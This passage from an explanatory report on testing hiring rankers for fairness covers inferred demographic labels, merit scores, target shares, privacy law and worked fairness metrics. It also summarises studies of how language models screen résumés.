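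If labelling errors are unrelated to rank, they shrink every ranker's gap by the same factor. A comparison on a common pool would still put the rankers in the right order, although all of them would look fairer than they are. This no longer holds when a ranker and a labelling tool rely on the same clue. Suppose a ranker places women with obviously female names lower, and the tool labels only those women as women. Women with ambiguous names, whom the ranker places higher, are then counted as men, and the measured gap could exceed the true one.

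Testers can correct some of this. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, start from a standard correction for the size of a group:

corrected share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the third row, the tester measures a minority share of 22%. The tool wrongly labels 15% of the majority as minority and correctly labels 85% of the minority, so the corrected share is (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15), or 10%, which is the true share.

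Those two error rates are hard to know for a particular search, because people who match a query for nurses, for example, may differ from the people on whom the tester checked the tool. Jaenich and colleagues run the same query on a separate set of people whose groups they know, measure the tool's error rates among the top results, and use those rates for the correction. On the Wikipedia articles from the 2022 TREC collection, this method estimated the fairness of rankings better than earlier methods.

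The correction estimates how many women are in the top 20 but doesn't identify them. It also assumes that, within each group, people with known labels resemble those without, which may not be true if people chose whether to provide their labels.

### Age

Age is a number, but most fairness measures need groups, so testers have to draw a line somewhere. Take ten candidates with these ages, from first place to last:

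44, 31, 47, 28, 42, 35, 58, 38, 55, 61

The employer interviews the first five candidates. If "older" means 40 and over, three of six older candidates and two of four younger ones get an interview, which is 50% each. If it means 50 and over, none of the three older candidates and five of the seven younger ones do. The same ranking can therefore result in equal interview rates or in no older candidate getting an interview, depending on the age cutoff.

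*Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no cut point. It checks whether the older or the younger candidate ranks higher in every pair. In this example, the older person ranks lower in 31 of the 45 pairs and higher in 14. The difference divided by the number of pairs, (31 − 14) / 45 = 0.38, is Kendall's τ (tau), a standard correlation between two orderings. The fairness score is 1 minus the absolute value of τ, which gives 0.62 here, where 1 is fair and 0 means the list runs strictly by age.

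The team also built an algorithm that swaps neighbouring candidates until the ranking reaches a chosen score. They compared it with methods that first divide people into bands, and tried one of these with two to ten equal-sized bands. On four real datasets, the banded methods reached similar levels of fairness but changed the original order of merit more. This is good evidence that bands waste information when correcting a ranking, although the team used its own band-free measure to judge every method, and that measure suits its algorithm.

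The measure detects only a steady tendency for rank to rise or fall with age. If a ranker places people of about 40 above both 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds, the two effects can cancel out and give a perfect score. A tester is safer recording exact ages, choosing several cut points for age bands before seeing any rankings, and reporting the results for those bands beside the band-free score.

### Gender

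Most datasets allow only two values for gender. The chess and equestrian federations that supplied Ghosh and colleagues with data make everyone register as a man or a woman, and the tools that guess gender return only those two answers. Non-binary people are therefore missing or mislabelled, and no measure computed from such labels can show how a ranker treats them.

Adding a non-binary option to the form solves only part of the problem, because a pool may contain only one or two non-binary people. Merging them with women would give a larger group but hide any difference between the two groups. It is more honest to record their answers and state that the group is too small to measure.

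Inferring gender from photographs introduces another error. Ghosh and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that face-analysis systems identified gender less accurately for darker-skinned people. Labels from such a system would be least reliable for darker-skinned women, whose treatment a tester might most want to check.

### Nationality

Nationality strictly means citizenship, but testers often use it to cover ethnic origin, country of birth, migration history or whether someone feels foreign. These can all differ for the same person. A French citizen born in Paris to Algerian parents may belong to an ethnic minority without being a migrant. A German who moved to Spain last year is a foreign citizen but may not belong to a minority in any sense that matters to an employer.

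Saldivar and colleagues asked their CV donors separately whether they belonged to an ethnic minority and whether they felt foreign. Feeling foreign is worth recording, but it can't replace a question about citizenship.

Group categories also differ between countries. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, note that the United States has standard official categories of race and ethnicity, whereas in the EU the relevant divisions vary by country and include migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent. The American categories change too. A 2024 revision added a separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, which the version LinkedIn uses lacks. These categories also don't indicate nationality, since someone with the surname Diaz may come from a family that has been American for generations.

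A useful record has separate fields for citizenship, country of birth, ethnic origin, and where the person studied and worked. Places of study and work are included because a ranker may score candidates from a foreign university differently, whatever their citizenship, country of birth or ethnic origin.

### Disability

A deaf programmer, a wheelchair user, someone with depression and someone recovering from cancer may all tick the same disability box, yet their résumés may have nothing in common. One may have a two-year gap, another may list a special school, and a third may show no sign of a disability.

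An average over all disabled candidates can hide serious harm to some of them. Suppose a ranker moves ten disabled candidates with career gaps down 30 places each and leaves twenty other disabled candidates where they were. The average drop is only ten places. A yes-or-no label for disability wouldn't let the tester discover the difference between the two sets of candidates. Recording a few broad types of condition, or whether the disability affected the person's career history, might reveal it.

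Many disabled people also have good reason not to tell an employer that they are disabled. Those who do may have a visible condition or need an adjustment at the interview, so their results may not apply to disabled people who don't disclose. A tester could not fill in the missing labels from people's names.

### LGBTQ+ status

Whether someone is LGBTQ+ is rarely recorded, and a name doesn't reveal it. Membership of an LGBTQ+ staff network or charity is weak evidence, because some members are supporters who are not LGBTQ+ and most LGBTQ+ people don't list such a group. LinkedIn considered estimating members' race from their affiliations but decided against it, partly because affiliations are unreliable evidence of identity. That objection seems at least as strong for inferring whether someone is LGBTQ+.

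In practice, the labels have to come from self-reports or from whoever writes the invented résumés. Either way, they should record sexual orientation and gender identity separately. A gay man's résumé may contain no sign of his orientation, whereas a trans woman may have certificates or publications under a former name, which software could fail to match to her. A single LGBTQ+ label would average their results together, and a tester couldn't separate them afterwards.

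### When fair-ranking algorithms use guessed labels

Some fairness-aware rankers need group labels as input. Ghosh and colleagues tested DetConstSort, which LinkedIn developed. It reorders a list so that each group has at least its share of places at every cut-off. For example, if women are 40% of the pool, at least four of the top ten must be women.

In simulations, the team gave random scores to invented people from three or four racial groups, 1,000 per group, and had the algorithm produce a top 300. They repeated this 100 times at each of several levels of accuracy in the group labels. The rankings became less fair as the labels became less accurate. When the labels were bad enough, some rankings were less fair than the lists the algorithm started from.

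The team then used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 start-up founders by funding, and 1,115 riders by rating. Everyone in these rankings had stated their own gender. Three crowdworkers labelled each person's race from a photograph, and the team dropped the 2% to 6% of people on whom no two workers agreed. The algorithm reordered each list once with these reference labels and once with each guessing method's labels. The team always measured fairness with the reference labels.

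For chess players, rankings based on guessed labels were much less fair than those based on the reference labels, and one combination of tools led to a ranking less fair than the original. That combination labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, so the algorithm gave them places meant for Hispanic players. The actual Hispanic men had less representation than in the original ranking.

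All five founders whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian. Another tool mislabelled three high-ranking Black men, and the algorithm compensated by moving two low-ranking Black men almost to the top. The riders' rankings came closer to the fair version overall, but the correction put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they did not have in the original ranking.

Throughout, the rankings kept nearly all of their quality as measured by nDCG, so a tester who measured only quality would have missed the problem. A tester who measured fairness with the same guessed labels would also have missed it, because the five founders guessed to be Hispanic would have counted as Hispanic and the algorithm would have appeared to work. When comparing rankers, the tester should therefore take group labels from a different source than any of the rankers use.

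Ghosh and colleagues advise against giving guessed labels to fair-ranking algorithms unless the guesses are extremely accurate. To test how accurate labels need to be, Olulana and colleagues later flipped the gender labels of between 0% and 100% of people in four datasets. They compared DetConstSort with a ranker that learns to equalise exposure during training. Both usually gave men and women more equal exposure than a ranker that ignored gender, up to an error rate of 15% to 20%. In their summary, the team set the limit lower, at about 10%.

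They also found that DetConstSort withstood errors better than the trained ranker. This is partly because there were only two groups. If every label is wrong, a pool that is 78% men appears to the algorithm as 78% women, so it reserves the same places for the same people and produces the same ranking as it would with perfect labels. Ghosh and colleagues combined gender with four racial categories, so errors could scatter people across many groups and were less likely to cancel out. This may explain why the same algorithm did so much worse in their study.

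### Measuring with self-reports from 6% of members

LinkedIn wanted to check its rankers for racial bias but had race labels for only about one in seventeen US members. One option was to adjust the survey results statistically for who had answered. Osoba and colleagues report that this adjustment gave the right direction of bias, but they couldn't estimate its size reliably.

The company instead estimates probabilities with a method called BISG, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where the members of each group live. For surname *s*, location *g* and group *r*:

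P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / the same product summed over all groups

In a made-up example from Badrinarayanan and colleagues, someone called Washington in a Puerto Rican postcode has a 90% chance of being Hispanic and an 8% chance of being Black.

LinkedIn then counts this person as 0.90 of a member in the Hispanic average and 0.08 in the Black average, rather than labeling them Hispanic. This avoids assigning a race to anyone, which the company had ruled out on principle.

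The system protects privacy by splitting the data between two teams, one holding the race probabilities and the other the ranker's results. Each team encrypts its data before sharing it, and software joins the two sets without letting either team see a person's identity, race probabilities and results together. The software outputs only the group averages in readable form. The system also randomly changes about 5% of the self-reports, so nobody can be certain that a given record is true. Members can opt out.

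This shows that a large company can measure bias without keeping a table of its members' races, but the measurement is weaker. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that people whose name and address fit several groups count almost equally in all of them, which makes the measured gaps smaller.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 30%. If names and addresses suggest a 70% chance of belonging to the first group for half the candidates and a 30% chance for the other half, the weighted averages are 41.6% and 38.4%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.2. Assigning each candidate to their more likely group would have left a gap of 8 points. LinkedIn's own estimates are often uncertain too, and in about nine in ten of them even the most likely group had a probability below 0.825.

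Osoba and colleagues found no statistically significant racial disparity in the two ranking systems they tested. Because the method can make a disparity look much smaller than it is, this is fairly weak evidence that none exists. It is stronger evidence against a very large disparity than against a moderate one.

### Why combined groups disappear first

If a pool of 200 candidates for one job is 50% women, 30% over 50 and 10% disabled, and these attributes are unrelated, it will contain about three disabled women over 50. A tester could draw some conclusions about each attribute separately, but almost none about a group of three people.

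Label errors accumulate when a group is defined by several labels. If each of three labels is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only 73% of people have all three labels right. When the group is small, nearly everyone is outside it, so even a low error rate can wrongly add more people than the group has real members.

Researchers then remove or merge the small groups that remain. Ghosh and colleagues dropped combinations of race and gender that made up less than 1% of a list, so a group of 32 chess players would not appear in their results. The 1,730 synthetic CVs contain no combinations because the generator needed at least 20 matching originals.

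Even single categories can be too small to test. One of LinkedIn's tests compares candidates in neighbouring positions in the ranking, and it needs enough of these comparisons between every two groups. Six racial categories make 15 pairings, so the team merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. This made the test more sensitive to a disadvantage shared by the three merged categories. But if the ranker put Black members lower and Hispanic members higher, the two effects could cancel out and the test could show no difference.

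For privacy reasons, LinkedIn also requires a minimum number of people before it will run a measurement. The practical solution is to decide early which combinations of groups matter and recruit or generate enough candidates for them.

### What privacy law limits and permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using data on ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and certain other attributes unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This restriction covers most information about disability and much of what an LGBTQ+ label contains. Age, gender and citizenship are ordinary personal data, which still require a legal basis but face fewer restrictions. Disability and LGBTQ+ status, the hardest attributes to infer, are therefore also the hardest to collect lawfully.

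Consent is awkward in hiring because applicants may feel unable to refuse a possible employer. This is less of a problem for a tester who builds a common pool from CVs donated for research, as in the FINDHR project, because the volunteers don't risk a job by saying no.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, use specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the protected data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

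American rules can also conflict. According to Olulana and colleagues, consumer lenders may not discriminate on protected grounds but are largely barred from collecting the information that would show whether they do. LinkedIn excluded residents of some US states from its measurements because of local privacy laws. In one test, ranking quality for every racial group was below 80% of the figure for all users, which Osoba and colleagues attribute mainly to these exclusions. The groups could still be compared with one another, but the results may not hold for people in the excluded states.

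## Deciding who is qualified and what a fair ranking would look like

A fairness measure compares a ranking with a standard that the tester has to choose. The standard consists of a merit score, which determines who deserves a high place, and a target distribution, which determines what share of the top places each group should get. Changing either one can turn the fairest ranker in a comparison into the least fair, even though the rankings stay the same.

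### Where merit scores come from

Many employers have years of records of whom they interviewed or hired, so past decisions are the easiest source of merit scores. But these records show whom recruiters preferred, not necessarily who would have done the job well. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examines companies that sell hiring assessments and explores several risks, including those that come from choosing what the software should predict.

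A field experiment on age discrimination shows how misleading such records can be. Researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. The applicants had comparable skills and experience but differed in age. *The Illusion of Fairness*, a reanalysis of the data by Sariola, Button and colleagues, reports that employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. If a tester used these callbacks as merit scores, older applicants would count as less qualified only because employers had discriminated against them.

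Test scores can disadvantage a group even though they don't depend on a recruiter's opinion. On the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, average scores in 2015 were 598 for Asian students, 534 for white students, 457 for Latino students and 428 for Black students. Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposite ways to interpret such a gap. Under "what you see is what you get", scores reflect ability closely, so ranking by score is fair. Under "we are all equal", the groups have the same ability, and the gap comes from unequal schooling or a faulty test. Data can't settle this, because nobody can observe ability except through more tests and records. A tester can also take a position between the two. If some families pay for test preparation, their children's scores may overstate their potential, which is a reason to adjust the scores even if the groups do differ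 somewhat in ability.

Another option is to ask experts. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (first version 2025, since revised), Webster had three recruiters, with an average of 18 years' experience, rate three résumés against the jobs they were written for. The résumés' average scores were 76, 55 and 33, and all three recruiters put them in the same order, although individual scores varied. But these were easy cases. The strongest candidate was a senior finance manager applying to be a finance director, and the weakest was a call-centre team manager applying to be a senior vice president. Recruiters may agree much less about two similar candidates, and they may share the prejudices that make past decisions unreliable. Crowdworkers are cheaper, but most know less about the job.

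Testers can also decide who is better qualified when they write the résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal rule. For each job, a candidate's attributes are divided into relevant ones, such as skills and degrees, and irrelevant ones, such as names. Candidate A is better qualified than candidate B if A has all of B's relevant attributes and at least one more. If their relevant attributes are identical, they are equally qualified.

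This rule doesn't need anyone's opinion of the candidates, but it relies on the job description to list the right qualifications. It also can't rank many pairs of real candidates. If one nurse speaks an extra language and another has an extra certificate, the rule ranks neither above the other, because each has a qualification the other lacks.

### How a biased merit score rewards a biased ranker

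Suppose eight people apply for a job and the employer will interview four. Four applicants are younger (Y1 to Y4) and four are older (O1 to O4). The recorded merit scores come from a manager who takes 20 points off every older applicant. One ranker has learned to copy the manager's scoring. Developers have corrected a second ranker so that it ranks applicants by their true suitability.

| Applicant | True suitability | Recorded merit score | On biased ranker's shortlist | On corrected ranker's shortlist |
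|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 90 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| O1 | 85 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Y2 | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| O2 | 75 | 55 | No | Yes |
| Y3 | 70 | 70 | Yes | No |
| O3 | 65 | 45 | No | No |
| Y4 | 60 | 60 | No | No |
| O4 | 55 | 35 | No | No |

A tester who has only the recorded scores will treat the top four, Y1, Y2, Y3 and O1, as the qualified applicants. The biased ranker shortlists all four, so it looks both accurate and fair. The corrected ranker shortlists only three of them, the one older applicant and two of the three younger ones, so it looks biased against younger people as well as less accurate.

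The applicants qualified by true suitability are Y1, O1, Y2 and O2. The corrected ranker shortlists all four, while the biased ranker leaves out O2, one of the two qualified older applicants. A measure that doesn't account for merit would have flagged the biased shortlist in this case, because it has three younger people and one older person from an evenly split pool.

Sariola and colleagues found a similar problem with the real callbacks. They trained classifiers to predict who would get a callback, then had each classifier select the top 16% of applicants, matching the overall callback rate. The experiment used comparable résumés for both age groups, so unbiased employers should have called both groups back at the same rate. To approximate those employers' decisions, the team estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances. Guided by these estimates, they removed callbacks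 from younger applicants and added callbacks for older ones until the rates were equal.

A common way to reduce bias is to resample the training data so that both groups have the same callback rate. The classifiers then appeared to treat the age groups alike when judged by the original callbacks, but still showed a gap of about 10 percentage points when judged by the corrected ones. When the team also made the two groups less comparable, as they might be in an employer's own records, a classifier could appear to discriminate against younger applicants while actually discriminating against older ones.

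The exact size of the hidden gap is uncertain because the team had to estimate which applicants' callbacks to change. An employer would have a harder problem because real applicants in different age groups may differ in their qualifications, so nobody would know how many decisions to correct.

A fairness requirement can sometimes compensate for biased labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves this for yes-or-no classifiers trained on data that mislabels some qualified members of one group as unqualified. Under certain conditions, requiring equal acceptance rates across groups among people labelled qualified yields the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. Also requiring equal rates among people labelled unqualified doesn't work, because in the affected group they include qualified people, whom a good classifier should accept.

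This doesn't apply directly to a shortlist of fixed length. In the example, marking O2 down moved Y3 into the recorded top four. The corrected ranker fails the requirement because it rightly leaves Y3 out.

### Whether a ranker can recognise merit

A ranker that sorts candidates at random gives each group, on average, a share of the top places equal to its share of the pool. Over many jobs it would pass a fairness test based on pool shares, but it wouldn't help an employer find qualified candidates. If 20 of 100 candidates are qualified, a random shortlist of ten includes two of them on average. A good fairness score therefore means little until the tester has checked that the ranker places qualified candidates above unqualified ones.

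Castleman and colleagues ran this check on nine language models. They collected 186 job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write base résumés that met exactly the required qualifications for each job. Weaker versions lacked one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions added up to three preferred ones. Each model under test saw two résumés at a time and could choose one or decline to choose. Gemini and Claude were also among the nine models tested, but neither consistently did better on résumés it had written. The table shows five of the nine models, and its ranges cover the results for the Gemini-written and Claude-written résumés.

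| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Errors in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% |

A model can score near 50%, the rate expected from random choice, without guessing, because declining to choose counts as an error. Most of Llama 3.3 70B's errors were of this kind. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better on the closest pairs, but in 65% of its errors it chose the weaker candidate. A ranker that has to put everyone in order can't decline, so these scores don't show how well the models that decline more often would rank a full list.

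When candidates were equally qualified, the correct response was to decline to choose. For software engineers whose résumés differed in signals of race or gender, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When required to choose, the models tended to select white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognising the stronger candidate but still selected groups at unequal rates.

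On real résumés, anonymised and taken from Reddit, the models' share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points, though the order of the models stayed much the same. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better, since the larger and newer ones in the study generally did.

Castleman and colleagues argue that a model that passes these tests on pairs can also produce a coherent ranking of a whole pool. This claim seems too strong, because the tests cover only pairs in which one candidate has everything the other has, or in which the two are equal. Among candidates with different strengths, a model could still place A above B, B above C and C above A.

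Webster looked for systems that seem fair because they can't judge candidates, a problem the audit calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". The audit covered 13 versions of eight free AI chatbots. Each rated the three résumés, with names removed, for all three jobs. For a human resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR candidate 83 out of 100, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. The fast version of Grok gave the same candidates 92, 92 and 89.

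Grok had looked neutral when Webster tested it with different names. Adding a name associated with Black, Hispanic or white people did not change the average score Grok gave the finance and HR résumés. The weakest résumé scored between 0.6 and 4.8 points lower with a name than without one.

However, Grok did respond to some of the résumés' content. It scored one service-industry résumé 15 for the finance director job, but scored another 92 when it was full of finance terms used nonsensically. It seems to have reacted to vocabulary, which would have given an advantage to candidates who knew the right jargon. Because the audit used so few résumés and jobs, it is good evidence that this kind of failure exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

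If 50 candidates all score 92, something else has to decide their order, such as the date they applied. A tester would then be measuring whether that tie-break is fair to each group.

### Four targets for one ranking

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and 20 of them are aged 50 or over. Ten of the 25 qualified applicants are in this group. People aged 50 or over make up 30% of the local labour force. A ranker puts three of the older applicants in its top ten.

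| Target for the older group | Places in the top ten | Verdict on a ranking with three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each group | 5 | Two too few |
| Share of the pool | 2 | One too many |
| Share of the qualified | 4 | One too few |
| Share of the population | 3 | Exactly right |

Which ranker is judged fairer depends on the target. A rival ranker with four older people in its top ten would be closer to the targets based on equal shares and on shares of the qualified, but further from the other two.

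Equal shares make sense when the aim is for each group to be equally visible, as in an image search for engineers. They work badly for small groups, since two disabled applicants out of 100 can't fill half of a ten-person shortlist. The target also depends on how many groups the tester creates. With five age bands instead of two, each band's target falls from 50% to 20%. An employer who reserved half the places for a group regardless of who applied would also struggle to show that this wasn't a quota.

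The case for using shares of the pool is that applicants from different groups are equally qualified on average, or that any differences come from circumstances they aren't responsible for. Zehlike and colleagues link the second reason to luck egalitarianism, the view that such circumstances shouldn't determine people's prospects. One way to apply this view is to rank each group separately and take the best people from each list.

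In their example of eight university applicants, four of whom are women, the top four by score include one woman. To match the pool, the university would have to replace a man whose score is 10 with a woman whose score is 8, which lowers the total score of the four from 47 to 45. The man could object that he lost his interview because of his sex. The woman could reply that the scores were biased against her, and whether she is right depends on how well they measure merit.

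American discrimination law often starts with something close to this target. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while other laws cover age and disability. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) explains that people can challenge an apparently neutral hiring practice under Title VII if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that the disparity comes from job-related criteria that are necessary for the business, which makes the dispute about who was qualified.

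Basing each group's target on its share of the qualified applicants fits what philosophers call formal equality of opportunity, in which the best-qualified person wins and irrelevant traits don't count. This target is probably the easiest for an employer to defend, but it carries over any bias in the merit score and depends on where the tester sets the qualifying score. If a lower qualifying score means that 40 applicants qualify, 12 of them older, the older group's target falls from four places to three, and a ranking that gives them three places changes from unfair to fair. A broader objection is that some people had fewer chances to gain the qualifications. Substantive equality of opportunity requires comparable chances throughout life, including in education.

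A population target can account for people missing from the pool. The pool in the Barcelona audit had nobody aged 55 or over, so the pool target for that group would be zero. But the group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, so a population target would require one or two of them in the top ten. Every ranker would miss that target because rankers can only order the candidates in the pool, so a population target is better for judging recruitment as a whole than for choosing between rankers.

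The moral case for a population target can draw on the philosopher John Rawls. Zehlike and colleagues describe a Rawlsian approach that tries to make people's future prospects more equal, even if the outcome of the current competition seems unfair. In practice, it is difficult to decide which population to use. For a surgeon's job, the general population includes many people who couldn't do the work, while the population of trained surgeons reflects earlier barriers to training. Title VII doesn't require employers to give preference to a group merely because its share of the workforce is below its share of the local population.

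Measuring a ranking against a target is legally different from changing the ranking to meet it. Zehlike and colleagues warn that reordering candidates at the decision stage could be unlawful in the United States. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because they showed racial disparities. They write that reordering is an option in the EU if other methods fail to comply with anti-discrimination law.

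When comparing rankers on a common pool, it is often most useful to report both each group's share of the pool and its share of the qualified candidates. If the two lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the merit score, and the tester should check that score before choosing a ranker.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

Two rankers can place women equally low for different reasons. One may favour years of experience, which women in the pool have fewer of, while the other may rank candidates lower for having women's names. Comparing group shares wouldn't show this difference. Yu and colleagues developed a method and a dataset, PopResume, to separate these effects.

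They divide the effect of gender on a candidate's score into three parts. The first operates through education and work experience, which they treat as legitimate. The second operates through proxies, in this case name and address. The third is the direct effect, which the first two don't explain.

The following invented figures show how the method works. Each row gives the average score that a ranker would assign.

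| Gender | Name and address typical of | Qualifications typical of | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Women | Women | 70 |
| Man | Women | Women | 72 |
| Man | Men | Women | 73 |
| Man | Women | Men | 74 |
| Man | Men | Men | 76 |

The total effect is 76 − 70, or 6 points. The direct effect is 72 − 70, or 2 points, because only gender changes between the first two rows. The other 4 points come from qualifications and proxies. Men's qualifications add 2 points when the name and address are typical of women (72 to 74), and 3 points when they are typical of men (73 to 76). The method averages these to get 2.5 points. The same calculation for proxies gives 1.5 points.

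Estimating these effects requires data in which gender is realistically related to education, experience and other attributes. Many tests only change the name on a résumé, which loses those relationships. Yu and colleagues therefore took the gender, race, age, state and education of employed Americans in five common occupations from a national survey. They estimated years of experience from another survey, chose first names to fit each person's gender and age, and chose surnames to fit their race. They then used fixed rules to turn these records into 60,884 résumés.

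Language models, including some that can read images, then scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The team analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race).

- In 53 combinations, both qualifications and proxies had a statistically significant effect.
- In 6, only qualifications did.
- In another 6, only proxies did.
- In 6, the direct and indirect effects pointed in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have missed them.

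The team also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, although these résumés didn't state gender or race. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred gender or race from other information and used it in their scores. This is plausible, but the distinction between direct and proxy effects is doubtful here. A model can learn a candidate's gender only from something in the résumé, most obviously the first name, which the method already counts as a proxy. The team also grouped the values of variables that had many, to make its estimates more stable, so the analysis may have counted some effects of specific names as direct. The method also has to estimate how a model would score men with names typical of women, and the data contains few such men.

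Whether an effect is legitimate also depends on what the job requires. If women have fewer years of experience because they cared for children, the method treats their resulting lower scores as an effect of qualifications. But if three years are enough to do the job well, a ranker that rewards fifteen may disadvantage women without good reason. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes could be classified differently.

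PopResume includes only people aged 18 to 44, so it can't show how rankers treat workers in their fifties or sixties. The team also hasn't tested whether the method finds the right amount of bias. They suggest building models with a known bias, such as one that works through names or education, and checking whether the method detects it.

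## Computing the fairness metrics

Ten people apply for a job, six from group A and four from group B. A1 to A4, B1 and B2 are qualified and have a merit score of 1. The other four are unqualified and score 0. Two rankers order all ten, and the table puts the unqualified candidates in parentheses. Each place has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + place), the same attention curve as for the six engineers.

| Place | Weight | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
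|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | A1 | B1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | B1 | A2 |
| 4 | 0.43 | A3 | A3 |
| 5 | 0.39 | A4 | A4 |
| 6 | 0.36 | B2 | (A5) |
| 7 | 0.33 | (A5) | (A6) |
| 8 | 0.32 | (B3) | B2 |
| 9 | 0.30 | (A6) | (B3) |
| 10 | 0.29 | (B4) | (B4) |

Compared with Ranker 1, Ranker 2 moves B1 from third place to first, B2 from sixth to eighth and B3 from eighth to ninth. This change is better for group B by some of the usual metrics and worse by others. Metrics that need a target use group B's share of the pool, which is 40%.

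### Impact ratio at top k

A group's selection rate is the number of its members in the top k divided by the number in the pool. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the group selected most often, so 1 means equal rates. (The four-fifths rule in American employment guidance compares this ratio with 0.8.)

In the top five, both rankers place one of the four B candidates (25%) and four of the six A candidates (67%), which gives a ratio of 0.25 / 0.67 = 0.375. In the top seven, Ranker 1 has two B candidates and five A candidates, for a ratio of 0.60. Ranker 2 has one B candidate and all six A candidates, for a ratio of 0.25.

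The metric assumes that everyone in the top k benefits equally and nobody below it benefits. That assumption fits an employer who interviews the first five people in any order, but not a recruiter who phones the first candidate and stops if the call goes well.

It also changes in large steps when groups are small. As long as group B is the disadvantaged group, the ratio at top five can only be 0, 0.375 or 1, so replacing one A candidate with one B candidate can raise it from 0.375 to 1, or perfect equality. As with the six engineers, the result also depends on k. The two rankers tie at top three, four, five and nine, but Ranker 1 is well ahead at six, seven and eight.

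### Skew and MinSkew

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the measures LinkedIn used for its recruiter search. Skew compares a group's share of the top k with its target share:

skew = ln(share of top k / target share)

Zero means the group has exactly its target. The logarithm makes twice the target and half the target equally far from zero. In the top five, group B has 20% of the places and a target of 40%, so its skew is ln(0.5) = −0.69 under both rankers. In the top seven it is −0.34 under Ranker 1 and −1.03 under Ranker 2. (In their worked example, Geyik and colleagues give ln(0.5) as about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

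MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, and MaxSkew is the highest. In the top five, MinSkew is −0.69 (group B) and MaxSkew is 0.29 (group A). MinSkew is convenient when there are many groups, because one number shows how underrepresented the worst-off group is.

Skew is minus infinity when a group has nobody in the top k, because it is then the logarithm of zero. This happens with Ranker 1 in the top two, and it is the normal result for small groups. If 2 of 100 candidates are disabled, a random top ten contains neither of them 81% of the time, and MinSkew is then minus infinity even though the ranking is unbiased. Geyik and colleagues note that the calculation may need adjusting to avoid this, but then the size of the adjustment determines the score. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, advise against skew partly because it is unbounded.

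LinkedIn also used NDKL, which covers the whole list. It is a weighted average, over every place *i*, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the groups' shares of the list so far from their target shares. The divergence is the sum over groups of share × ln(share / target), and the weight is 1/log₂(1 + *i*). A score of zero is fair. Ranker 1 scores 0.20 and Ranker 2 scores 0.24. The higher score doesn't show that Ranker 2 is less fair to group B, because more than four fifths of it comes from first place, where Ranker 2 puts a B candidate. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL can't distinguish a bias against a group from an equal bias in its favour.

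### FA\*IR's test of every prefix

A prefix is the part of a ranked list from the top down to a given position, such as the top three. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) tests every prefix, so the tester doesn't have to know where the reader will stop reading.

The test imagines filling each place by tossing a weighted coin that picks the protected group with probability *p*, the minimum share. If *x* members of the group appear in the first *i* places, the test calculates how often the coin would produce *x* or fewer. The ranking fails if that probability is at or below the significance level at any place. With a minimum share of 0.4 and a significance level of 0.1, a ranking needs at least:

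- nobody from the group in the top four
- one person in the top five to eight
- two people in the top nine to eleven
- three people in the top twelve

Both rankers pass. Ranker 2 comes closest to failing at seventh place, by which point it has listed only one B candidate. In seven tosses, the coin would select at most one B candidate 16% of the time.

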